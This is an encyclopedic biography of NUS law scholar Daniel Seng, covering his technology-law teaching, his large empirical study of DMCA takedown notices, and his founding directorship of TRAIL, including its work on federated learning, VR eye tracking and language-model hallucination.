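# Daniel Seng: technology law scholar at the National University of Singapore and founding director of TRAIL

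## Education, legal practice and teaching at NUS

Daniel Seng (in full, Seng Kiat Boon, Daniel) is an associate professor at the National University of Singapore (NUS) Faculty of Law. He works on information technology law, intellectual property and evidence, and directs the faculty's graduate programmes in intellectual property and technology law. In December 2019 he became founding director of the faculty's Centre for Technology, Robotics, Artificial Intelligence and the Law (TRAIL), a research centre he led until 2025. Much of his research concerns the demands copyright owners send to internet intermediaries to remove material from the web. These intermediaries are companies, such as search engines and hosting services, that carry or point to material others supply.

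### Degrees and legal practice

Seng studied law at NUS. The dean of the faculty, Andrew Simester (2026), lists him with the class of 1992 in *Letter from the Dean*. He then took the Bachelor of Civil Law, a postgraduate degree, at Oxford. According to his staff profile, NUS Law's *SENG Kiat Boon, Daniel*, he took a first at both universities and received Oxford's Rupert Cross Prize in 1994. The prize is named after an Oxford scholar of the law of evidence, a subject on which Seng still writes. *Daniel Seng*, an entry in the commercial course directory Coursalytics, dates the first degree to 1988 to 1992 and the second to 1993 to 1994, which is consistent with the years NUS gives.

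He qualified as an advocate and solicitor in Singapore and became a partner at the law firm Rajah & Tann, where he headed the technology practice. The NUS Law profile gives no dates for the partnership or for his first appointment at NUS. It describes him as "concurrently" director of research in a technology law group at the Singapore Academy of Law between 2001 and 2003, which implies that he held another post in those years. That post was probably at the university, because the previous sentence in the profile concerns his teaching. This leaves open whether he joined the firm before the faculty or moved between them.

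He later went to Stanford Law School for research degrees, the JSM (a master's) and the JSD (a doctorate). Coursalytics dates the master's to 2009 and 2010, but the NUS profile gives no year for either degree. For the doctorate he studied copyright takedown notices, writing and testing software that used machine learning and natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. While at Stanford he was also a non-residential fellow of CodeX, the university's centre for legal informatics. He later traced the way NUS teaches technology to what he saw in California.

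### Law in technology, and technology for lawyers

In a course on the legal issues that technology raises, students apply legal reasoning to new facts. They might ask who is liable for a collision when software was driving the car, or whether anyone owns the copyright in a picture that a program made. They can partly answer such questions with cases and statutes alone. A course on how the technology works teaches them, say, what a statistical model does with its data, or why a program that writes fluent English can invent a court judgment. A lawyer who has taken that course is better placed to question an expert witness, or to notice that a client's contract doesn't match the system its engineers describe.

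Helen Winkelmann, the Chief Justice of New Zealand, visited on 16 July 2024 and asked how the NUS law faculty prepares its students for technology. According to TRAIL's *Year in Review 2024* (2024), Seng told her that the effort began when he returned from Stanford, where he had watched Silicon Valley lawyers struggle with technical questions in their dealings with clients. The faculty first introduced courses on legal issues in technology, which he called "law in tech". Students without a technical background could not fully grasp the issues they were supposed to analyse, he said, so NUS had added law and technology classes to teach the foundations and produce better lawyers in the original field.

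Winkelmann agreed, and added that lawyers generally dislike mathematics but would have to become comfortable with it. Seng replied that Singapore's law students and some apex courts are also uncomfortable with mathematics, above all with statistics. In his view, without statistics we would lack much of our ability to understand AI and its consequences for society.

Seng told this recollection to a distinguished guest, and a centre he then co-directed published it, so it is good evidence of his reasons but weaker evidence of the faculty's. It is consistent with his earlier comments in Litigation Edge's *Technology Law LL.M.s* (September 2020), an article on specialist law degrees. There he described technology lawyers as people with "a good understanding of both law and technology", and argued that they need both to protect customers while leaving room for technological innovation.

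His lectures also explain the technology before the law. In the last quarter of 2024 he spoke at the law schools of Fudan University, Shenzhen University and South China University of Technology in China on the prospects and legal risks of large language models. These are AI systems that produce and analyse language after training on large amounts of text. According to TRAIL, Seng began with the models' basic concepts and working principles, for an audience from both law and computer science, then turned to the legal risks of their false statements. He closed by urging that the next generation of lawyers and legal scholars learn what such systems can do and where they fail.

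In October 2020, Seng also spoke to a group of scholars at NUS's engineering school. He told them that although the law is slow to address particular inventions, it already contains a framework for an engineer's legal, moral and ethical responsibilities. He argued that this framework sometimes requires more than obeying existing rules, and that engineers can help shape it.

### The 2020 curriculum review

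The faculty's first review of how it taught law and technology ran from January to October 2020. NUS Law was preparing for a staff retreat, held online that year, at which it would discuss changing the curriculum in response to legal technology, and it formed a working group to examine the ground beforehand. Seng and a research assistant, Shaun Lim, prepared the group's studies. TRAIL's *Year in Review 2020* (2020) lists them:

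- a survey of the staff who ran compulsory courses, on bringing technology into those courses
- an inventory of the technology law electives that the faculty offered or planned to offer
- an analysis of how many students enrolled in the existing electives and so met the subject at all
- a survey of similar courses at other law schools
- a survey of what online self-learning platforms offered on coding and the use of software
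- interviews with practitioners, judges and members of Singapore's legal service on the skills that lawyers ought to acquire as practice changes

The group concluded from these that the existing and planned technology law electives were adequate and deserved continued support, but that the faculty should take steps to expose students to the new technologies lawyers use in practice. According to TRAIL, the final report received "broad agreement from the Faculty". TRAIL's summary does not give the number of interviews or mention any dissent, so it is unclear how strongly judges and practitioners argued for this, or whether they wanted the same things.

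The conclusion only partly fits the problem Seng described to Winkelmann, which was that students lacked the technical background to follow the legal issues. The working group was concerned with the tools of legal practice, which a lawyer may learn to use without knowing much about how they work.

While the review was still under way, David Tan, then vice dean for academic affairs and deputy director of TRAIL, launched the Law and Technology Primer, a short webinar series that introduced the faculty's undergraduates to the field. It ran in September and October 2020 and February 2021, and was compulsory for first- and second-year students and optional for third- and fourth-year students. Seng gave the opening overview, on autonomous vehicles, cryptocurrencies and AI-generated works. Lim introduced empirical legal research, and Benjamin Wong, a junior member of the faculty, covered privacy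 and data protection. David Tan covered liability for social media posts, including defamation, sedition, contempt of court and copyright infringement. Rajesh Sreenivasan and Steve Tan, two practitioners from Seng's old firm, spoke about how technology affects legal practice.

In his director's message in the 2020 review, Seng called the series a crash course in the fundamentals of technology and its implications for law. Judging by the topics, the series spent most of its time on the legal implications. The organisers also hoped to interest students in the electives, and a survey of lively legal problems was a sensible way to do that.

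### From webinars to a compulsory course

In May 2022 NUS announced a more permanent change. Students who entered from August 2022 would take two new compulsory technology courses in their third year. NUS Law noted the press coverage in *In The Straits Times on 4 May* (2022), and Litigation Edge summarised the plan in *Singapore Law Schools Adding Technology-Related Curriculum*. One course would cover both the "law of technology", meaning the regulation of technologies such as blockchain and autonomous vehicles, and the "technology of law", meaning how analytics and machine learning are changing legal practice. The other would teach data literacy. Wayne Courtney, by then the vice dean for academic affairs, said the two courses were in addition to 30 electives in intellectual property and technology law.

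For those students, NUS Law's *Schedule for Completion of LLB (Hons)* places Law & Technology in the first semester of the third year, alongside Evidence and Quantitative Reasoning. Every student must now complete Law & Technology, but it carries only four of the degree's 96 compulsory credits, the same as Quantitative Reasoning and half as many as Evidence. Pairing it with a course in quantitative methods addresses the complaint about statistics that Seng made to Winkelmann.

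Seng's part in this is harder to establish. The working group reportedly stopped short of recommending a compulsory course, and Courtney presented the new ones to the public. Seng's dates also don't quite match the schedule. He placed the new classes in the year before Winkelmann's visit, which would be 2023, but a student who entered in August 2022 and followed the schedule would have reached the third year in August 2024, a month after the visit. An earlier run for another group of students would explain the difference, but neither TRAIL nor the faculty mentions one.

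Seng's staff profile lists one current course, Law and Technology, which is also the only course that NUS's lists firmly connect with him. In January 2026 the faculty was offering an elective in his field, "Artificial Intelligence, Information Science & Law", but NUS Law's *AY2025/2026 Semester 2 Law Elective Courses* (2026) does not name the teachers. Seng is not listed as a convenor of the intellectual property and technology courses open to graduate certificate students in the first semester of 2025/2026.

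Teaching at NUS Law now includes the use of AI. In his letter of April 2026, Simester described work with the legal AI suppliers Harvey and Lucio and the law firm WongPartnership to bring current tools into the degree. Two of Seng's colleagues, Mervyn Cheong and Ang Si Yi, built chatbots that simulate witnesses so that trial advocacy students can practise questioning. Singapore Law Watch reported in August 2026 that the faculty was also limiting AI use by barring first-year students from legal AI tools such as Harvey and moving almost all first- and second-year compulsory courses from open-book to semi closed-book examinations.

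### The graduate programmes

Seng now directs a Master of Laws, a graduate certificate and a graduate diploma, all in intellectual property and technology law. According to NUS Law's *Masters Programmes 2021*, the Master of Laws takes a year of full-time study and requires 40 to 44 credits. Students who want the specialisation named on their degree must earn at least 24 of those credits in it.

NUS's *Graduate Certificate in Intellectual Property & Technology Law* is intended for working intellectual property lawyers, in-house advisers, managers of patent and trade mark portfolios, and executives who license technology. Students take three courses, worth 12 or 13 units in all. Anyone who has not passed a general course in intellectual property, at NUS or in another common law jurisdiction, must begin with the foundations of the subject. For the first semester of 2025–26, the certificate also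 offered courses in electronic evidence, entertainment law, fashion law, privacy and data protection, licensing, and the trade rules of the digital economy.

The diploma is open only to people who have completed the certificate. Under the rules in NUS Law's *Graduate Diploma in Intellectual Property & Technology Law* (2024), applicants need an average of at least C+ in the certificate and then have two years to earn another 12 to 14 units, usually through three more courses. Some courses run for 13 weeks, while others fit 27 hours into three weeks, mostly in the evenings, which suits people with jobs. Part-time students share classes with undergraduates and master's students, typically with up to 50 in a room. The three diploma courses cost S$11,988 for citizens and permanent residents and S$17,658 for others.

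Seng's successors at TRAIL wrote in its *Year in Review 2025* (2025) that he had stepped down "to pursue a new role" as director of these programmes. He already held at least part of that role in October 2020, when he gave a webinar for prospective master's students and TRAIL described him as director of both the centre and the Master of Laws in Intellectual Property and Technology Law. He may have added the certificate and diploma in 2025, or the faculty may have combined three separate jobs into one. TRAIL does not say which, and the programme pages for the certificate and diploma name no director. *Dean's Welcome*, the faculty's page for prospective master's students by Simester and Varottil, lists Seng as director of the master's programme and also, though this is out of date, as director of TRAIL.

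## The Stanford study of copyright takedown notices

For his doctorate, Seng studied how copyright owners use the takedown procedure in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 US law that shields internet intermediaries from copyright liability if they meet certain conditions. Mark Lemley, a scholar of intellectual property at Stanford, supervised the thesis, *An empirical study of DMCA takedown notices* (2015). In it, Seng counted the notices, searched them for errors and built a statistical model of how Google responded. In *The State of the Discordant Union* (2014), the published version of the count, he noted that American trade agreements had spread the takedown procedure to Singapore, Australia and South Korea, among others, and that the European Union and China had used it as a template.

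### How a takedown works

A copyright owner who finds an unlicensed copy of a song or film online can send a takedown notice, a formal demand for removal, to the intermediary that hosts the copy or links to it. One notice can contain many takedown requests, each usually giving a single web address. The sender must sign the notice, identify the copyrighted work, say where the infringing material is and supply contact details. They must also state a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised, and declare that the notice is accurate and that they may act for the owner. The penalty for perjury applies only to the claim of authority, so a sender who is careless about web addresses does not risk it.

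An intermediary that promptly removes the material or disables the link owes no damages for its users' infringement. It may refuse, but it then loses this protection, and if the owner sues, a court applies the ordinary rules of copyright liability.

A hosting company must also notify the user whose material it has removed. The user can then send a counter-notice, in which they dispute the removal as a mistake, identify themselves and accept the jurisdiction of a US court. The company forwards it to whoever sent the takedown notice. Unless that sender seeks a court order, the company must put the material back between 10 and 14 business days after receiving the counter-notice.

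A judge therefore becomes involved only if somebody sues. The Senate report on the bill described a balance between a rapid response to infringement and users' interest in not losing material without recourse. The process is quick and cheap, but nobody independent examines the claim before the material is removed, and an intermediary usually risks more by refusing a valid notice than by complying with an invalid one.

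### Half a million notices

Seng took his takedown notices from Lumen, a public database then called Chilling Effects. Wendy Seltzer started the database in 2002. Harvard Law School's *Shine On* traces the idea to a conversation between Seltzer and Jonathan Zittrain about legal demands that affect behaviour without reaching a court. The DMCA does not require anyone to publish takedown notices, but Google, Twitter and some other companies voluntarily send Lumen copies of theirs.

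Seng's software downloaded the notices, pausing five to ten seconds between them to avoid overloading the site. He then wrote programs to read about fifteen formats of notice and extract 36 items from each notice, including the owner, the sender, the work and the web addresses. The main earlier study, by Jennifer Urban and Laura Quilter in 2006, covered 876 notices, while Seng had more than half a million. The law blog Written Description (2015) remarked that nobody else had attempted an analysis on this scale.

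The thesis reports 4,387 notices with 15,274 requests in 2009, and 443,911 notices with 54,263,600 requests in 2012. That works out at about 3.5 requests per notice in 2009 and 122 in 2012. The 2009 ratio is too low, because the notice totals cover every recipient while the request totals cover only notices sent through Google's web forms. Seng also gives figures for Google's forms alone:

| Year | Notices | Requests | Average requests per notice | Median |
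|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 2,434 | 15,274 | 6.3 | 1 |
| 2010 | 7,374 | 27,035 | 3.7 | 1 |
| 2011 | 56,404 | 2,685,474 | 48 | 2 |
| 2012 | 435,063 | 54,263,600 | 125 | 4 |

The average fell between 2009 and 2010, then rose thirteenfold in a year. The rise coincided with the start of Google's Trusted Copyright Removal Program, which let selected senders submit requests in bulk for automated processing. Google did not publish a list of members, so Seng identified about fifty from the "Trusted User" signatures on their notices, the earliest dating from March 2011. In 2012 these members sent 80% of the notices and 91.5% of the requests. He also found surges in January 2012, around the time two bills to strengthen copyright owners' remedies against piracy sites failed in Congress, and in April. The programme may therefore better explain how owners could send so many requests than why they wanted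 to.

Large senders differed in how many requests they put in each notice. The Recording Industry Association of America put 7.6 million requests into 2,211 notices, whereas its British counterpart, the BPI, sent 187,345 notices averaging 37 requests each. Most senders were much smaller, and about 65% of them sent a single notice in 2012.

Seng questioned whether the programme had improved the quality of requests. Excluding two outliers, Google granted an average of 96.2% of members' requests, compared with the 97.5% it reported overall. The 96.2% is Seng's unweighted average across members, so a firm with a few thousand requests counts as much as the Recording Industry Association. Weighting by volume would probably lower the average, because Google granted only 85.0% of requests from the programme's heaviest user, an enforcement agent called Degban.

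Seng found 89 counter-notices for 2012, or 0.02% of that year's notices. Only two concerned Google's search results, although search accounted for 99.9% of the requests. This is partly because the legal duty to inform a "subscriber" applies to a hosting company's customer, but not obviously to the owner of a website that Google lists. Google accepts counter-notices about search anyway, but a site owner may never learn that Google has removed a page from the results.

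Other explanations are less troubling. Infringers are unlikely to want to identify themselves and risk a lawsuit, and a user whose host removes a file can post it elsewhere. Seng did not claim to know which explanation accounted for most of the lack of counter-notices. The 89 counter-notices are good evidence that people hardly use the safeguard, but they don't show how many removals were wrong.

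### Errors that a program can find

To measure errors directly, Seng checked whether the notices met the law's formal requirements. He calls three of these "functional": identifying the work, locating the infringing material and giving contact details. An intermediary can disregard a notice that fails any of these three. If only the signature or one of the declarations is missing, the intermediary must contact the sender and allow a correction.

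According to the thesis, almost every notice had its signature and declarations, but 8.3% of the 2012 notices did not properly identify the work or the material. At least 1.3% of requests had what Seng called substantive errors, meaning they named the wrong copyright owner or gave a web address that no longer worked.

One of Seng's tests concerned Megaupload, a file-hosting site that US authorities shut down in January 2012. Senders kept asking Google to remove links to it and to similar defunct sites, and Seng counted 414,139 of these invalid requests. Every sender had declared that its notice was accurate. Eight of the thirty largest senders made no such requests, so he concluded that the mistake was entirely avoidable.

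Counting requests to remove Megaupload links after the site closed is a clever test because a dead link is useless whoever owns the film, so the test requires no view on copyright law. These errors did little direct harm, since removing a dead link takes nothing away from readers. They make up about 0.7% of the 57 million requests in Seng's data and are better evidence of careless automation than of lost speech. A sender that does not notice a famous site has closed may also fail to recognize a film review or a licensed copy, but the Megaupload count does not measure how often that happens.

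### Modelling Google's decisions

Google said it had rejected only 2.5% of the requests it received in 2012, but did not publish its method for deciding. Seng used machine learning to reconstruct that method from the outcomes of 55 million requests. His model drew on 20 features, including the sender's identity, the targeted website, the declarations and the description of the work. It had a precision of 79.8% and a recall of 84.0%.

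Precision is the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of actual positives that it finds. Among 1,000 typical requests, Google would reject 25. If "positive" here means a rejection, the model would find 21 of those and wrongly predict rejection for about five others.

In the abstract of his thesis, Seng does not say whether the positive outcome was a rejection or an acceptance. A rule that predicted acceptance every time would have 97.5% precision and 100% recall on the full set of requests, so Seng's figures would be poor if they described acceptances. They probably describe rejections, unless he tested the model on a sample with a different mix of outcomes.

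Seng concluded that Google largely complied with the DMCA, especially in its use of titles to check requests, but he found anomalies. Google accepted requests with no description of the work, mostly ignored faulty web addresses and tolerated programme members with high rejection rates. A later version of the paper, *Who Watches the Watchmen* (2015), which draws on 21.8 million requests from 2011 to 2014, is more critical. There Seng calls the results the first empirical confirmation that nobody oversees how intermediaries respond to notices. (The titles are confusing: in the thesis, *Who Watches the Watchmen?* was the study of errors, and the model appeared as *Trust but Verify*.)

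In this version, leaving out the title made rejection more likely, but leaving out the description improved a request's success by up to 40 times. That figure presumably refers to odds, because a success rate of 97.5% cannot rise fortyfold. Multiplying the odds by 40 would raise the rate to about 99.9%. Requests about software and video games failed more often than those about books, art or films.

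A model of this kind shows which features correlate with rejection, and Google's engineers might describe their system quite differently. Still, the missing descriptions are hard to reconcile with careful checking. Seng blames the design of the DMCA, which gives intermediaries a reason to comply with notices rather than reject them.

### Proposed reforms

Several of Seng's proposals would place more responsibility on senders. He would strengthen the declarations in a notice, require senders to validate every request before submitting it, and give intermediaries effective remedies against senders who knowingly misrepresent the facts. He would also put repeat offenders in the "slow lane" of a two-tier system. This idea seems the most practical, since bulk senders care about speed and an intermediary could impose the delay without going to court.

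Seng also wanted Google to explain how its bulk programme worked and publish each member's success rate. Search engines would have to make their best efforts to contact the owners of delisted pages, or provide a tool that let owners check for themselves. The thesis adds a duty to publish reasons for decisions, and the later version of the model paper proposes protecting an intermediary from liability when it explains a rejection in good faith.

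Seng also wanted to ban notices that bundle claims about unrelated works, because he feared that a small copyright owner's single request would wait behind thousands of others. The ban probably would not help much. Google's 435,000 notices for 2012 contained 2.2 million separate claims, so the ban could have produced more than two million notices without reducing the number of web addresses to check. Seng answered that software could fill in the repeated details for senders, but that would not shorten the queue.

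### Missing notices and legal judgment

Seng's evidence comes from companies that chose to disclose their notices, and the analysis of requests covers Google alone. For the whole period, the database held six notices to Facebook and none to Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Twitter reported 6,646 notices for 2012, but Seng could find only 2,426. Google was still Lumen's largest contributor in 2022. That year, Lumen's project manager, Adam Holland, said that policymakers rarely asked for the data (Berkman Klein Center, 2022).

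The most important gap is YouTube, which handles most copyright complaints through Content ID, a private system that compares uploads with owners' reference files. Those complaints do not reach Lumen. The Kluwer Copyright Blog (2018) described a study of 1,834 YouTube parodies of pop songs, 32.9% of which were removed for copyright reasons between January 2012 and December 2016. Parody often raises the question of whether the law permits the use, which neither Content ID nor Seng's programs could settle.

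To answer questions of that kind, researchers have to read the notices and look at the material. Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield did this in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, first released in 2016, for a random sample from more than 100 million requests made over six months in 2013. In 4.2% of the sample, the material did not match the work that the sender claimed to own, and 28% of the requests sampled had features that raised clear questions about their validity. They later published the statistical work as a peer-reviewed article (Urban, Schofield and Karaganis, 2017).

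The 28% is far above Seng's 1.3%, but it counts "questionable" requests, which are not necessarily wrong, and Seng presented his figure as a minimum. Techdirt's *DMCA's Notice And Takedown Procedure Is A Total Mess* breaks down the larger figure: 15.4% of requests raised doubts about the statutory requirements, 7.3% involved a possible fair use defence, and 2.3% concerned subjects that the DMCA does not cover. Seng's programs could look for the first kind of problem but largely could not detect fair use, which permits some copying for purposes such as criticism and parody. The mismatches are the fairest comparison, and the human reviewers found more of those too.

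Urban and her colleagues also examined requests about Google's image search, which mostly came from individuals and small businesses. They had doubts about 72% of these requests, or 36.8% after leaving out one prolific sender, according to their summary of *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*. Human senders can therefore be less reliable than automated ones. Seng's data are consistent with this, since Google granted only 85.2% of the requests that appeared to come from individuals.

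Seng's model considerably weakens the argument, made by defenders of the system, that Google's high acceptance rate proves notices are accurate. An intermediary that rarely checks whether a link works will accept many bad requests. The human reviewers' doubts may not always have been justified, but the acceptance rate alone cannot refute them.

### Later work

Seng published the study of errors, *Copyrighting Copywrongs*, in 2021. Shaun Lim, who had worked with him on the NUS curriculum review, helped update the statistics, and Holland gave them access to Lumen's data. The new dataset covers 3.4 million notices and 1.17 billion requests from 2011 to 2015. Over those years, the annual number of notices rose from 125,281 to 1.31 million, and the number of requests rose from 3.8 million to 565 million. By 2015, the average notice contained 431 requests.

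At least 5.5% of the notices did not describe the copyrighted work, and at least 9.8% contained an empty request, the wrong website or an inactive address. These rates can't be compared directly with the 8.3% and 1.3% in the thesis because the categories differ. The 9.8% is also a share of notices, whereas the 1.3% is a share of requests. A notice with hundreds of requests is more likely to contain at least one bad address, so the error rate for notices will be higher than the rate for requests. The change of database also affected the counts. Lumen had 125,281 notices for 2011, whereas Seng had originally found about 72,000, so his early totals were also minimums.

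Seng estimated that the 2015 requests covered at least 1.13% of the roughly 50 billion indexed web pages, assuming none were duplicates. That is a big assumption because automated senders issue hundreds of millions of requests, so the true share may well be lower.

By then the European Union had adopted a directive under which large content-sharing sites must also try to prevent removed material from reappearing. Seng argued that accurate notices are essential to such a rule. A mistaken notice under the rule could lead sites to block a lawful work repeatedly.

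By October 2021 he had worked on five papers using the database and analysed 203 million complaints and 5.66 billion web addresses, according to NUS Law's *Lumen Researcher Interview Series* (2021). He has also written a book chapter on the automated detection of counterfeits in online marketplaces. A program can compare an uploaded song with the original recording, but matching is less helpful for detecting counterfeits because an advertisement for a fake handbag may show a photograph of a real one.

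More recently, Seng has used language models to analyse takedown notices. His earlier programs searched for fixed fields and keywords, while a language model can also interpret the sender's free text. Somebody would still have to compare its answers on a question such as fair use with a lawyer's. His published error rates appear to stop at 2015, but Lumen is still collecting notices and has posted a review of its 2025 statistics, so he has plenty of newer material.

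## Founding and leading TRAIL, 2019 to 2025

TRAIL opened formally on 5 December 2019, at a two-day privacy conference that drew about 100 people to the law faculty's Bukit Timah campus. Edwin Tong, then Singapore's senior minister of state for law and health, launched it, and CLAIR, a robot Seng had built, handed him a gift. According to TRAIL, it held the conference jointly with the EW Barker Centre for Law & Business, an existing research centre in the faculty. TRAIL had already been running events since at least 20 August, when George Williams, the dean of law at the University of New South Wales, gave its first seminar, on how automating government decisions can both strengthen and weaken the rule of law.

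*Artificial Intelligence & Technology*, an early NUS Law brochure, lists two tasks for the centre. The first was to inform debate, mainly through research and publication, on legal, ethical and regulatory questions about information technology, AI, data analytics and robotics. The second was to work with similar centres abroad on interdisciplinary research and on possible guidelines and standards for key industries. TRAIL had no power to make rules, so any influence would have to come through the people who read its papers or attended its events.

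Seng was TRAIL's first director. NUS News' *NUS Law launches new Centre for Technology, Robotics, Artificial Intelligence & the Law* names two deputies, David Tan from the law faculty and Chang Ee-Chien from the NUS School of Computing. TRAIL's *Year in Review 2023* (2023) lists only one deputy director, Jungpil Hahn, another computing professor. Lawyers were always the large majority of the academic fellows. Two of the first twelve, Reza Shokri and Yair Zick, came from computing, and at the end of 2023 three of the 18 fellows were computer scientists.

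The link with computing was most useful when a legal question depended on how a system worked. In July 2020 Seng chaired a discussion of privacy and contact tracing during the COVID-19 pandemic. Chang explained how Singapore's SafeEntry and TraceTogether systems operated and compared them with the approaches of Taiwan and South Korea. A lawyer cannot learn from the statute alone what such a system records and who can retrieve the records, and these facts help determine whether it intrudes too far.

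Before its launch, TRAIL signed cooperation agreements with two centres at Melbourne Law School, one for media law and one for intellectual property, and with the Law and Technology Centre at the University of Hong Kong. The agreements provided for visits by academics, doctoral students and research fellows, but the pandemic stopped most travel within months. In March 2023, TRAIL and a centre at the Chinese University of Hong Kong co-organised a conference in Hong Kong on the law of virtual worlds. TRAIL later signed a similar agreement with Oxford's intellectual property research centre, as AppliedHE's *NUS Law partners with Oxford Intellectual Property Research Centre to boost research* reported.

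### The journal issue and the SLATE seminars

TRAIL's first flagship project was a special issue of the *Singapore Academy of Law Journal* on law and technology, edited by Seng and published in April 2021. He received 21 proposals, and the issue contained 12 papers. Eight came from the centre's leaders, fellows and research staff, and the other four from Stanford, Drexel, Tallinn University of Technology and Sichuan University. TRAIL fairly described the issue as a chance to display the expertise it could call on. For that reason, the issue is little evidence of how the same papers would have fared with an outside editor.

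In *Introduction*, Seng (2021) responded to the American judge Frank Easterbrook, who in 1996 compared a "law of cyberspace" to a "law of the horse" and argued that lawyers would do better to discuss the separate issues than to force them under one heading. Seng conceded that Easterbrook was right in many respects, because the internet had become part of almost everything people do. But he still thought "technology law" was a useful broad label now that data analytics, cryptography, AI and robotics were affecting so many areas at once. He divided it into the "law of technology" and the "technology of law", phrases that also described the faculty's new compulsory course in 2022.

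Some of the papers were about cryptocurrency, employee privacy and whether data can be property. Others were about AI in judicial decisions and software that helps people without lawyers prepare documents.

The issue also supplied the first material for the Seminars on Law and Technology (SLATE). TRAIL's *Announcing the Seminars on Law and Technology* (2021) introduced the series that March. Authors presented a paper and discussed it with practitioners, judges and other academics. According to a university report of the time, David Tan started the series, but Seng's successors later credited Seng with establishing it. The first four seminars took place within about a year, and the next four took until September 2025.

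Seng spoke at the third event, in September 2021, with Stephen Mason of the Institute of Advanced Legal Studies in London. They asked whether anyone could ever disprove a deepfake in court, and how parties should handle evidence that AI systems generate, such as automated transcripts. TRAIL's *Artificial Intelligence and Electronic Evidence* (2021) gives their answer, which is that careful use of the existing law of evidence can deal with many of these problems, but lawyers and judges must know how to analyse them. Lord Sales of the UK Supreme Court joined the panel, and Justice Judith Prakash of Singapore's Supreme Court moderated.

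Mason returned in 2025 for the eighth seminar, which Seng moderated, and criticised the presumption in England and Wales that computers are reliable. This presumption requires the party who doubts a computer to prove the fault. In the British Post Office scandal, misplaced trust in the Horizon accounting software led to grave miscarriages of justice. Mason proposed that the parties first agree on the undisputed facts, then resolve the disputed ones through technical disclosure and expert evaluation. He admitted that experts are scarce and expensive.

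Seng had already cited the Post Office scandal in November 2023, when he replied to a paper by Shen Weiwei of the China University of Political Science and Law. Shen argued that exposing how algorithms work could damage national security, social order or private interests. Seng answered that transparency matters more as AI replaces human decisions, and that none of those interests should be an absolute bar to it. The scandal supports his argument well on private interests, because the secrecy harmed other people. It supports him less on national security, where disclosure itself may cause harm.

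Other seminars covered property, probability and copyright. In 2024 Kelvin Low, who had written a paper with Seng on the subject, argued that the law should not treat digital files as property, partly because proposals to do so rest on a misunderstanding of how computers work. In January 2025 Anthony Niblett of the University of Toronto distinguished using AI to establish facts, which have a correct answer, from using it to predict legal liability. If a program gives a claimant a 70% chance of winning, someone must still decide what a court should do with that number.

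David Tan's seminar on generative AI and copyright drew about fifty people in November 2023. For the cover of that year's report, he and Seng chose from more than a thousand images made with the program Stable Diffusion and retouched the result. They then asked readers whether this made the two of them joint authors under Singapore's Copyright Act.

Beyond the 2020 curriculum review, the centre also helped the faculty launch a Law and Technology course for senior students in 2023. The course included some Python programming. This is why Seng, speaking to New Zealand's chief justice in 2024, said the new classes had begun the previous year.

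### Federated learning and data protection

Federated learning lets hospitals build a diagnostic model together without pooling their patients' records. A central server sends each hospital the current model. The hospital trains it on its own records and returns only the changes to the model's numerical settings. The server combines the changes, updates the model and begins another round. Google and Singapore's data protection regulator both backed the technique.

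In *Federated Learning – Panacea or Puff?* (December 2019), Seng and Shokri argued that federated learning is no substitute for strong data protection law. Regulations often treat data more leniently once it is aggregated or its names are removed or replaced with codes. According to TRAIL's summary, these measures may not be enough, because data that the rules allow for federated learning can still reveal personal information, and an attacker may be able to extract more from the finished model.

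Models are often more confident about examples they have seen in training, and one known attack exploits this. An attacker who already has someone's details can submit them and judge from the response whether that person's record was in the training data. If all the records came from a cancer clinic, learning that someone's record was included would effectively reveal a cancer diagnosis.

The paper also considers differential privacy, a method that adds random noise to limit such leaks. In its basic form, adding or removing one person's record can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. When ε is 0.1, this limit is about 1.1, so an observer learns very little about any one person. When ε is 5, the limit is about 148. A lower ε needs more noise, which usually makes the model less accurate.

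Somebody therefore has to choose ε, and the formula does not determine how much risk a patient should bear or whether the hospital was entitled to use the records at all. Those are legal questions, which is the best reason to accept Seng and Shokri's conclusion. A supporter of federated learning could fairly reply that it removes the serious danger of a central store of raw records being stolen, and that regulators should give some credit for that.

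### What virtual reality headsets reveal

In September 2021 Facebook, which renamed itself Meta the following month, announced a US$50 million programme of research and partnerships on the "metaverse", a planned network of shared virtual worlds. TRAIL was among the first research institutes to receive a grant, for work on privacy and data use. Seng said in NUS News' *TRAILblazing a responsible future for the Internet* (2021) that researchers should address these issues while the technology was still being designed.

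A year later TRAIL invited scholars to apply for funding and chose four projects. Teams in Hong Kong, Australia and Estonia studied children's data, the misuse of avatars, and biometric data in public services. The fourth award went to Seng and Terence Sim, a computer scientist at NUS, for a study of headsets that track the wearer's eyes.

These headsets use small cameras to estimate where someone is looking. The software can draw that part of the scene in more detail, or let the wearer select a menu item by looking at it. By matching the wearer's gaze to what is on the display, it can also record what attracts their attention and for how long. People do not fully control where they look. Sim and Seng set out to analyse whether someone could misuse such records to infer a wearer's sexual, religious or political inclinations, a use that a person has hardly agreed to by accepting eye tracking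 for sharper graphics.

Three of the four teams had submitted their findings by Christmas 2023. TRAIL does not say which, but Sim and Seng were probably the fourth, because their project was still under way at the end of 2024. The centre then promised to present some of its research results in 2025. None of the events it lists for that year was about the headset study, so it remains unclear how accurate such inferences are. Inferences only slightly better than chance could still harm the people they label, but they would call for different legal rules from inferences that were nearly always right.

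The funding is also a reason for some caution. Meta makes headsets, its representatives attended the progress meetings, and one of the four awards went to a co-director of the centre that administered the money. David Tan, rather than Seng, coordinated the projects, which provided some separation.

### Can language models stop hallucinating?

The main legal risk Seng discussed in his lectures in China in late 2024 was hallucination, in which a language model presents a false statement as fact, such as an invented court case. According to TRAIL, he analysed the causes, discussed whether disclaimers and waivers work, and explained technical remedies with examples. He concluded that the tendency to hallucinate is inherent in large language models and unavoidable.

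He returned to the subject on 21 February 2025, when Kathrin Wahlmann, the justice minister of the German state of Lower Saxony, visited TRAIL with a delegation that included two judges. Seng described *Mata v Avianca*, in which a New York court sanctioned two lawyers who had cited cases invented by ChatGPT. He added that guidance for court users in Singapore and for judges in the UK makes the person using such a tool responsible for checking its output. The group discussed whether reliance on these tools would cut short the training of junior lawyers and judges, and what a model trained on a single judge's decisions could not do.

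The basic cause of false citations is that a language model learns to produce likely text. It can write a case citation with plausible parties, a year and a court whether or not the case exists. A disclaimer does not reduce these errors. It may help the supplier if a customer sues, but under the guidance Seng cited, a lawyer who files a false citation cannot pass the responsibility to the software.

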